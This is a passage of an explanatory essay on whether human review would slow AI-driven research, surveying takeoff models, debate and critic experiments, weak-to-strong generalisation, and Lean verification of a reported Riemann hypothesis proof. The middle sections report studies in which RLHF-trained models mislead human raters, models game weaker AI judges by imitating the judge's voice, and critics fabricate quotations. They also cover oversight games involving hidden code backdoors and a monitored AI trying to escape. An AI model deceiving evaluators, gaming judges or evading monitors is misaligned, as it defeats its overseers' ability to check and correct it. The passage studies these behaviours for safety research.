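The actual productivity gain seems to be below the threshold. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That is a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point, whereas reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold rise over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their productivity. But the gain per point appears to be growing. Two of the researchers, writing for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, call the estimate "very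 loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In this model, human review is part of human labour, not a separate factor. Human labour could become a bottleneck if AI can help with only some parts of research. Each improvement in AI would then add less to research as a whole, and the loop would weaken.

Verification also affects which parts of AI research speed up. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with work that is hard to check, such as designing a new kind of model. This could produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute used to train a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training then takes 50.5% of the original compute, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double, and further progress has to come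 from the other process.

This is the same speed-up formula, with s at 50 per cent, but the delay need not come from waiting for human reviewers. Progress slows because AI systems can't easily find out which of their ideas work, and skipping human review would not solve that problem.

### What the parameter r leaves out

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. The outcome depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly the percentage by which AI software improves when research effort grows by 1 per cent. Better software would then also increase research effort, so progress would gradually fade if r were below 1, continue at the same rate if r were exactly 1, and accelerate if r were above 1.

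Chan and colleagues cite very uncertain estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill derived from the history of three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The assumption in Cunningham and colleagues' first step is equivalent to r = 1, which is the threshold.

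Even an accurate estimate of r would not show whether human review slows progress, because r describes a world in which AI already does all the research. If people still had to approve each result, the speed of their review could limit progress even if r were 1.9.

The estimates of r already account for diminishing returns, one of the four frictions that Chan and colleagues list. Computing power could still be decisive. An explosion driven by software alone seems impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Training runs can take three months or more, though companies can keep improving a model they have already trained.

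Human review could be both a slow process and a task that resists automation. On tasks that resist automation, Chan and colleagues rely on an earlier paper. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Its simple simulation fully automates software research and automates 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the model becomes infinite.

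Such results depend on how well AI can make up for a shortage of human work. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating 13 per cent of tasks is enough for explosive growth. The model uses the standard Cobb–Douglas function, which rules out a bottleneck from tasks that only people can do.

The predicted limit on progress depends heavily on the formula, even when human review has a 10 per cent share in each. In a Cobb–Douglas model, output is AI work to the power 0.9 multiplied by human review to the power 0.1. If AI work grows 100-fold and human review stays the same, output grows 63-fold, and it can keep rising without limit as AI work grows. Under Amdahl's law, the same 100-fold increase gives a speed-up of only 9.2, and no increase in AI work can raise the speed-up above 10.

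Amdahl's law fits a company where a person must spend an hour reading every new program before anyone uses it. If the company can always cut that reading a little further by running more automated tests, the Cobb–Douglas function fits better. Catalini and colleagues also use a Cobb–Douglas function to combine human verification with other work, which is another reason their core equations contain no hard cap.

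World Commerce Review accepts that bottlenecks matter in practice. As AI labour became plentiful, each additional unit would add less, and growth would gradually slow unless AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough. Human review could hold back growth in such a model only if it were one of the tasks that AI didn't take over.

### A fixed delay for every new system

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that most models neglect the "generation time", the time it takes to get from one AI system to an improved one. He shows that growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

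Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 weeks to develop, the next takes 6, the next 3, and so on. An endless series of generations would fit into 24 weeks. Now suppose that people must review each new system for two weeks before it can work on its successor. The first ten generations then take 44 weeks instead of 24, and after that there can be at most 26 a year, so a singularity is no longer possible.

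Progress could still be very fast. If each generation were only 10 per cent better than the last, 26 generations in a year would make AI about 12 times better. Each generation's gain could also be larger than the last, and Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. A fixed delay would therefore prevent the most extreme kind of intelligence explosion but allow progress that most people would find bewildering.

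Progress would slow much more if each review took longer than the last. If each system were harder to evaluate than the one before, and review time doubled from a starting point of two weeks, people could finish only four reviews in the first year. This could happen if reviewers refused to approve a system until they understood it.

### When review sets the pace

Human review slows progress only if people insist on it and AI is a poor substitute for human reviewers. In the 100-day project, people originally spent ten days on review. The speed-up stays at 9.2 only if they insist on all ten days' worth and AI can't do any of it. Suppose instead that they insist on only half, and AI can do four-fifths of that half. People are left with one day of review, the project takes just under two days, and the speed-up is more than fifty. If people insisted on all the review but AI could do it as well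 as they could, and 100 times faster, the speed-up would be 100.

People could also insist on a human reviewer even when an AI system would do the job better. For example, a law might require a person to sign every safety assessment. This would slow progress for as long as the law remained in force, whether or not the person's review was useful.

Insistence on human review could come from several sources. Courts could make firms pay for more of the harm they cause, which would give them a reason to check AI outputs. Ord mentions enforced pauses when AI systems reach certain levels of ability, and limits on how much they may improve each month. The public can also slow AI for reasons unrelated to checking. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

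Human review would become harder to insist on as AI got faster. If a 100-day project includes ten days of review, doubling the speed of production cuts the total to 55 days, and dropping the review would save 18 per cent of that time. When production is 100 times faster, dropping the review would save 92 per cent. An AI company competing with others would therefore be under the most pressure to give up human review when review had become the main thing slowing it down.

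## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger systems

How much human review would slow AI progress depends partly on how well people can recognise bad work by a system more capable than they are. Nobody can measure that for superhuman work yet, so researchers create a smaller gap between a judge and an AI system and count how often the judge reaches the right verdict.

### How researchers create the gap

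Researchers can make the judge weaker than the system by hiding information from the judge, using a weaker AI model as the judge, or recruiting people who know little about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 from the arguments of AI systems, without seeing the scientific articles that the systems could cite. In all these designs, the researchers know the right answer, keep it from the judge, and compare judges who had some form of help with judges who had less or none.

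These gaps are not much like the one people would face with a superhuman system. Giving a judge the short story she hasn't read would close the gap, but giving someone a proof doesn't help if they can't follow it. A weaker AI model judging a stronger one is a closer match, though unlike a person, it usually resembles the stronger model in design and training.

The need for known answers is also a limitation, because it excludes questions that no one can answer. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, explained that this is difficult to avoid because a good test would use real tasks that have known answers but are too hard for people to judge unaided, and tasks that hard rarely have known answers.

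Leike's favourite way to test whether AI assistance helps evaluators is to plant a flaw. Researchers take an AI system's answer to a real question and make a second version with a subtle error. They show each evaluator one version, chosen at random, and give only some evaluators an AI assistant. Because the researchers know what they changed, they can measure whether the assistant helps people find the error, even if they can't tell whether the original answer was good. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that an assistant might detect the tampering rather than the error. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than the ones a system makes by itself.

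### Debate compared with a single adviser

Most debate experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the early results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help judges answer questions about a story. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges in the same situation, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

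Debate's advantage shrank when judges could see everything the debaters saw. An earlier study by Kenton and others (2024), which included mathematics, coding and logic, found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the gains in the story experiments may therefore have come from debaters finding the relevant passages. That would save readers time and let them check more, but it doesn't show that debate helps with arguments they couldn't follow.

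*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also hid the story, except for the quotations debaters chose to reveal. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, judges became more accurate as training made the debaters stronger, and no other method in the study showed a significant gain of this kind. The talk also mentions that one AI judge in earlier work had believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time, so almost any alternative would have looked good by comparison.

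Carro and colleagues ran the most informative recent test with human judges. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten topics in science and technology that few members of the public know about, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy wrote three arguments of up to 100 words, so the debate took about three minutes to read. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, so that prior knowledge could not account for the result.

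Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy made no significant difference, with 51.3 per cent correct before and 48.8 per cent after. This is good evidence that hearing both sides helps people correct a mistake. It is weaker evidence that their final verdicts are reliable, because random guessing would be right half the time. The experiments averaged about 100 judges each, and 100 random guesses would include 58 or more correct choices about 7 per cent of the time.

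A weighted vote among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but it takes several people's time per question. Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges who had read one debate would do better on a related question. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. They describe this as a benefit that carries over, but by their own statistical test the rise could easily be due to chance.

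AI judges gained less from debate. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9. Voting among AI judges did not significantly help. These results should worry any company that hopes to save human time by having weaker models judge the debates.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results. They hid only the correct answers. One AI model solved a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The test used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, with five pairings of stronger and weaker models. They scored judges on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three pairings,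 although in one of these the gain fell to 7 with simpler instructions. Debate made no significant difference in the other two.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges in those pairings also checked the solution much less often after hearing from a critic, and summarised its opinion as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but anyone planning to use debate could test both conditions in advance.

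One independent critique gave nearly all the benefit, and the exchange of rebuttals added nothing measurable. A person in the judge's place might therefore need to read only the solution and one critique.

A cooperative format may suit some judges better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems work through their disagreement step by step and present the judge with what they agree on. With one pair of systems, the weakest judges scored 6.3 per cent higher than with debate, but the stronger judges scored about 3 per cent lower. The result could matter because people may well be the weakest judges in future. However, when the format ends in agreement, the judge has little warning if both systems make the same mistake or both deceive her.

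### AI critics and false alarms

A critic can also help a person directly, without a debate. Leike reported an experiment in which people looked for flaws in three sets of summaries: one written by AI, one written by people, and one into which people had put subtle errors. Evaluators found more flaws in all three sets when they had critiques from an AI model, though he described the effect as still fairly subtle.

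Elasky and colleagues write that other researchers later found a similar benefit for computer code, but that critics sometimes report problems that don't exist. Larger models also write better critiques, but their own work is harder to criticise. Better critics therefore don't guarantee that checking will catch up with generation, because the work they check is improving too.

Reviewers have to spend time on false alarms. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 programs, of which 20 contain a serious bug. A critic flags 18 of those 20, and wrongly flags a tenth of the 980 sound programs. A person who follows up every flag then examines 116 programs to find 18 with a serious bug. She avoids reading the other 884, but misses the two faulty programs among them. If the critic flagged half the sound programs, she would have to examine 508, and might start to dismiss flags without looking properly.

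AI checkers disagree widely about how much to flag. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked for solutions to science problems that reach the right answer by a shortcut, avoiding the reasoning the problem is supposed to test. One such shortcut is bisection, which finds a number by repeatedly halving the range it could be in. Three AI models examined the same 300 solutions. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude each flagged about 26 per cent, and GPT-5.2 flagged 46 per cent, which would give a human reviewer about 60 more solutions to examine. A simpler checker, which looked only for mistaken steps, did worse, and only about 42 per cent of the solutions it flagged were really shortcuts.

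The same research found that AI checkers tended to miss shortcuts on problems too hard for them to solve. These misses made up most of the remaining errors. Adding people to review flagged outputs wouldn't catch them, because the checker doesn't flag them.

In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, however, critics didn't cause many false alarms. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critics were free to agree with a solution and hadn't been rewarded in training for persuading the judge.

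### Training a system to win approval

Developers use judges' verdicts to train AI systems as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's outputs, and researchers train a "reward model" to predict those ratings, then use its scores to train the system further. Yudkowsky expected this kind of training to teach a system to exploit its raters' mistakes.

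Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to mislead human evaluators without anyone intending it. They hired 35 people to assess answers to questions about long passages, and 10 students with programming experience to assess computer programs. Each group assessed a model's outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions or problems.

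Training barely improved the model's accuracy but raised human evaluators' approval of its work by 6 to 14 percentage points. On the passage task, with one of the two reward models, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent. Their overall error rate rose from 43 to 58 per cent, which is worse than random guessing. On the programming task, their error rate rose from 31 to 46 per cent.

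The model had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong programs passed the simple tests that the students wrote. On the programming task, training had encouraged this by rewarding any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests.

The evaluators also had only three minutes for each question about a passage of roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. This part of the experiment is therefore better evidence of a throughput limit than of a competence limit. People with enough time could have found the errors, and other readers with no time limit had supplied the correct answers.

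In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for Wen and colleagues' experiment. The code cut the passages so short during training that about 87 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the passages, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full passages to both a newer model and the reward model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was a deliberate part of a realistic design.

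Given this criticism, the original figures are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. They are better evidence about training with a judge who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, a position similar to that of a person rating work beyond their competence. The comparison is still imperfect because a superhuman system could often work out the right answer, while the model that saw only part of each passage usually couldn't.

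Other experiments have since found similar effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80 per cent of a model's responses got the top rating after RLHF, a 48 per cent increase. On a test about products for sale, its responses also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to mislead.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, replaced the human raters with AI judges and trained small models on school mathematics. In one run, 33 per cent of the answers were correct at first, and the judge accepted 68 per cent. After 150 rounds of training, only 9 per cent were correct, but the judge accepted nearly all of them, right or wrong. With a much larger judge, accuracy was still 33 per cent at the end, and the acceptance rate had risen only from 47 to 58 per cent. Even this judge accepted a fluent solution whose only error was in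 the last step, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

Wang also asked whether a judge's accuracy matters more than its lead over the system it judges, and one comparison suggested that it does. The judge with the larger lead was less accurate, and the system being trained learned to fool it 3.5 times sooner. If that were generally true, people might not become easier to fool just because AI systems got stronger. But Wang tested only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to settle the question, and in 11 of them the judge was at least as large as the model, the reverse of what people would face with superhuman systems.

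In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller, weaker model judging whether each solution was correct. When the judge worked alone, the trained model began to write comments that imitated the judge's voice, and these appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The model's scores kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

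They then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 when training used the correct answers. The critic thus added only about two percentage points, or 45 per cent of the gap between training without it and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy then stayed near its peak. On tasks where nobody knows the answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

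In early trials the critic soon won on almost every problem by writing long critiques, which persuaded the judge whether or not they were right. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, at the risk of leaving too little room to explain a subtle error. Some versions of the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training they rarely did, because the reward favoured attacking them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations. Giving the other side a chance to reply restored much of the lost accuracy.

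Debate training therefore reduced the problem Wen and colleagues had described, and the judge in this experiment really was weaker. It worked on problems with a single numerical answer, after the researchers saw the critic cheat and changed the rules. They could tell what to change because they had the correct answers.

### Learning from weaker teachers and easier problems

People wouldn't need to check the hardest outputs if they could train AI systems on work they were able to judge and trust the results to carry over. Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation test a version of this. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the standard procedure, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023:

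1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak teacher.
2. Train a large model on the weak teacher's answers, including its mistakes.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the "performance gap recovered":

(large model taught by the weak teacher − weak teacher) / (large model taught with correct answers − weak teacher)

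Suppose the weak teacher scores 60 per cent, the large model scores 75 after learning from it, and the copy that learned from correct answers scores 90. The large model has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap. A result of zero would mean it had done no better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues also tried making the large model more confident in its own answers, which could help it ignore the teacher's errors but would presumably reinforce its own errors too.

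Later experiments show that the method is fragile. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested it on degraded images, which differed from those the weak teacher had learned from. For 11 of 19 kinds of degradation, the strong model ended up worse than its teacher. This is a serious weakness for verifying superhuman AI outputs, where people would use the method precisely because the problems were unlike those they knew how to judge.

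*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that models improved more when their weaker teacher was closer to them in size. That is an advantage of a slow takeoff, in which each system might learn from one only slightly weaker.

In easy-to-hard generalisation, the teacher gives correct answers, but only to easy problems. Carlsmith's idea of training a system on level-one physics problems and testing it on level-two problems follows this design.

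Leike shares Carlsmith's worry that a system might behave differently on problems people can't check. The level-two test wouldn't reveal this, because researchers can also mark the problems in that test, and a system that knew this would have reason to behave well on them.

### How oversight changes as the gap widens

Most of these experiments measure one or two gaps. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to evade it, and rated both with the Elo system from chess. If the opponent's rating is D points higher, the overseer's chance of winning is:

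1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24 per cent of the time when she is 200 points behind, and 9 per cent when she is 400 behind.

Each AI model had one rating as an overseer in a particular game, one as an opponent in that game, and one for general ability. The general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model had enough general ability to play at all, then rise in a straight line, then level off when there was nothing more to learn.

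They illustrated this with a game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16 on successive turns is certain to win. Once a model has worked this out, being more intelligent gives it no further advantage. An overseer could therefore compete with a far more intelligent opponent in games of this kind.

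Engels and colleagues then tested four games that resemble oversight more closely. The table gives their estimates of the overseer's best chance of success against an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers work out which player is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
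| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a fault hidden in a program | Attackers improve much faster than inspectors | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly change | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent was by far the highest, but it is barely above the 50 per cent a judge would get by guessing. More encouragingly for debate, debaters with greater general ability were no better at persuading the judge.

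Several details make the code result less alarming. More capable models were better at writing faulty programs that still passed their tests, but the faults in those programs were no harder to spot than those in weaker models' programs. In the games the models actually played, even the best attackers did little better than 50 per cent against the worst inspectors. The 10 per cent estimate comes from fitted lines that Engels and colleagues assumed would never level off. The hidden faults were also simpler than real ones, and often obvious to people.

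Engels and colleagues also calculated what people would gain from a chain of oversight in which each generation of AI checks the next and every stage has to succeed. Leike had described a similar scheme, in which people use AI assistants they can check to help them judge work they can't check alone.

Whether stages help depends on which side has the advantage when both have the same general ability. Suppose the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and each extra point of general ability adds a point of skill on both sides. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, a single step succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24 per cent of the time and both succeed about 6 per cent of the time, so dividing the gap makes success less likely.

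If the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, a single step succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Two smaller steps each succeed 76 per cent of the time, so both succeed 58 per cent of the time. The benefit grows with the advantage. If both the gap and the overseer's advantage are 1,000 points, using five steps raises the chance of success from 50 to about 95 per cent.

A slow takeoff provides the small steps, but by this calculation they help only if, when systems are equally able, catching a bad output is easier than hiding one. The calculation also assumes that failures at different stages are independent and that a system that passes inspection can be trusted to inspect others. The experiments tested neither assumption, and the models playing the opponents were following instructions to misbehave.

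The risk accumulates with each new system, so doubling the time between systems would double the time before a permanent loss of control became more likely than not. It would also delay AI progress.

### Catching contradictions

In a consistency check, the checker asks a system two questions whose answers must agree and looks for a contradiction, so no one needs to know the right answer.

Chess programs play far better than any person, so few people can tell whether a program has assessed a difficult position correctly. But anyone can swap the colours of all the pieces, turn the board round, and let the other side move next. The result is the same position from the opposite side. Suppose the program gives White a 70 per cent chance of winning the original, but gives Black only 40 per cent in the swapped version. The true chance is the same in both, so the two errors add up to at least 30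 percentage points, and at least one assessment is wrong by 15 points or more.

When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, one fault they noticed was that the models learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. Someone who hadn't read the story could have caught this by swapping the two options, because a model that gives the same letter both times has contradicted itself.

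A computer can run consistency checks on millions of outputs, so they suit a throughput limit. They also give some protection where people have reached a competence limit, but they find only errors that cause contradictions. A chess program that overvalued knights by the same amount for both sides would pass the colour-swapping test every time. If developers trained a system to pass consistency checks, it could learn to make mistakes that are consistent with one another.

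The checker also can't tell from a contradiction which answer is wrong. She can let the program play on from a chess position and see who wins, but if the answers are about whether a new AI system is safe, she needs some other way to decide, or she has to hold the system back.

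## Mathematical proofs too long for people to read

A consistency check can show that an AI system has made a mistake, but it cannot rule out mistakes. In mathematics, software can confirm that an argument contains no false step, provided someone writes it as a formal proof in a computer language such as Lean.

Mathematicians turned to formal proofs before AI could write them, partly because human referees struggled with very long arguments. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than in a greengrocer's stack of oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and could say only that they were 99 per cent sure it was correct. In January 2003 Hales announced a project to produce a formal proof, and he finished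 it in August 2014.

### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement that, for any propositions P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true. Here h is a proof of "P and Q". The second line is the proof. It uses the rule `And.intro` to join the right half of h, which proves Q, and the left half, which proves P, in that order.

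To check the proof, Lean only has to match each piece with what the rule requires. A proof of "Q and P" needs a proof of Q followed by a proof of P, and the second line supplies them. If that line had `h.left h.right` instead, Lean would have found a proof of P where it needed a proof of Q, and rejected the proof. The check would be the same whether P and Q were about prime numbers or the flow of water.

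A long proof consists of many steps like this one, which can also use theorems proved earlier. Lean processes a proof in two stages, as Xataka describes. A large program, the elaborator, translates the author's proof, including any shortcuts, into a minimal logical language. A small program, the kernel, then checks the translation step by step. To trust the reasoning, people therefore have to trust only the kernel, which is short enough for experts to study closely.

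Even a small program can have bugs. In the summer of 2026, one in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. The usual protection is to check the same proof with several kernels written in different programming languages. Hindustan Times points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is sound.

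### What people still have to read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written above it. It can't confirm that the statement means what its title suggests.

The Riemann hypothesis takes up one line in Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean users share. It concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input. These have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is called the real part. Mathlib's definition is essentially that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

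Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis explicitly excludes 1. A textbook wouldn't bother, because the zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's zeta function has a value at 1 too. Someone who knew number theory but not Lean might take the exclusion for a mistake, and someone who knew only Lean might not notice if the definition failed to exclude the negative even integers, which would make the statement false.

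A wrong definition can also make a statement trivially true. Suppose an author defined the zeta function as 1 everywhere. It would never be 0, so no number would meet the conditions, and a very short proof would establish the "Riemann hypothesis". The kernel would be right to accept that proof. Reviewers therefore have to watch for placeholders. In May 2025, González announced on a Lean forum that he had formalised a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis in *MENTA v6* (González, 2025). Five minutes later, another user replied with a line of his code that described the zeta function as a stub, meaning a placeholder.

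Authors can also assume what they ought to prove, either by declaring a new axiom or by filling a gap with the word `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a step without proof and issue a warning. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that everything built on such a gap inherits it. A single Lean command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and a reader can compare them with the three that Mathlib normally uses.

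None of this human work grows with the length of the proof. An AI system may introduce thousands of its own definitions, but people don't need to read them to know that the theorem is true, because the kernel checks that the proof establishes Mathlib's statement of the theorem, and a useless definition can at most make the proof fail.

It also helps if the statement existed before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they and others built up the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib, including the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky's worry about having to trust an AI's informal account of its own theorem applies when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, but not in a case like this, where people settled what the theorem meant beforehand.

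### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Alpöge worked on his proof with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November 2026, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). The library he released on 20 November covers the Riemann hypothesis and its extension to a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions. On the first day, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* noted that reviewers would have to check the stated theorem and look for unfinished steps and extra assumptions. It expected this to take weeks.

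Most of the computer checking took hours. Sutherland (2026) recorded his checks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. By about 18:17, he had separately run every file through Lean's kernel, which accepted them all. An independent kernel called nanoda then accepted the whole proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it after 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads. A person who spent ten seconds on each line would need about 24 years of full-time work to read the proof once.

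The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organisation (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops the language, endorsed the statement. The communities used four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days before the proof appeared:

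- Is the formal statement correct? Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's definition.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same file.
- Does the code prove that statement? Members of the community wrote a separate file containing only the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
- Is the proof valid? Several kernels had accepted it. They worked from an exported copy, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

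The results still needed some interpretation. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped without a verdict because they didn't support one of the constructions in the proof. Another checker reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised it. The statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported copy, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reported that Sutherland's own run of that check was unfinished on 22 November. This discrepancy is small, because the official kernel had already accepted every file separately and other people were running the same checks.

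AI also helped with the checking. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Rubinstein repeated them with the same tool at the University of Waterloo, as described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic's AI had therefore both produced the proof and supervised its examination, but the verdicts came from the kernels. Both mathematicians published what others needed to repeat the runs, so anyone with a large enough computer can do so without Claude. Xataka reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the probability of anything being wrong was "approximately zero".

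### Making the proof readable

Alpöge acknowledged that he was not an expert in some of the mathematics Claude used. He also wrote that a written-out version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but said on 23 November that this was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). MeteoWeb still reported the figure as fact in December.

The formal proof turned out to be far longer than necessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The 76,000-line version proves the same five theorems as the original and is 99.6 per cent shorter. A day later, Rubinstein reported that six kernels had accepted it after a five-hour run. Because software could check each new version, the team could cut lines without risking an unnoticed gap. At ten seconds a line, a person could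 now read the proof in about five weeks, though they would not necessarily understand it.

Explaining the proof to people has gone more slowly. Rubinstein wrote a guide with help from three companies' AI systems, and its second version, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two fuller accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, also written with help from AI systems. At the start of December, nobody had completed an independent human review of either. Readers had raised minor points about terminology and technical details but had found no serious error.

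On 2 December, Olga Holtz, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. According to MeteoWeb, it gives the core of the argument without the computational detail and draws on Sernau's shorter proof and Rubinstein's guide. A note so short can show mathematicians why the method works, but anyone who doubts a detail has to check the longer accounts or the code.

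The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, had not decided by early December whether to award it. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that he expected it would take time to understand the proof, according to International Business Times.

### Results that people checked, and results that nobody has

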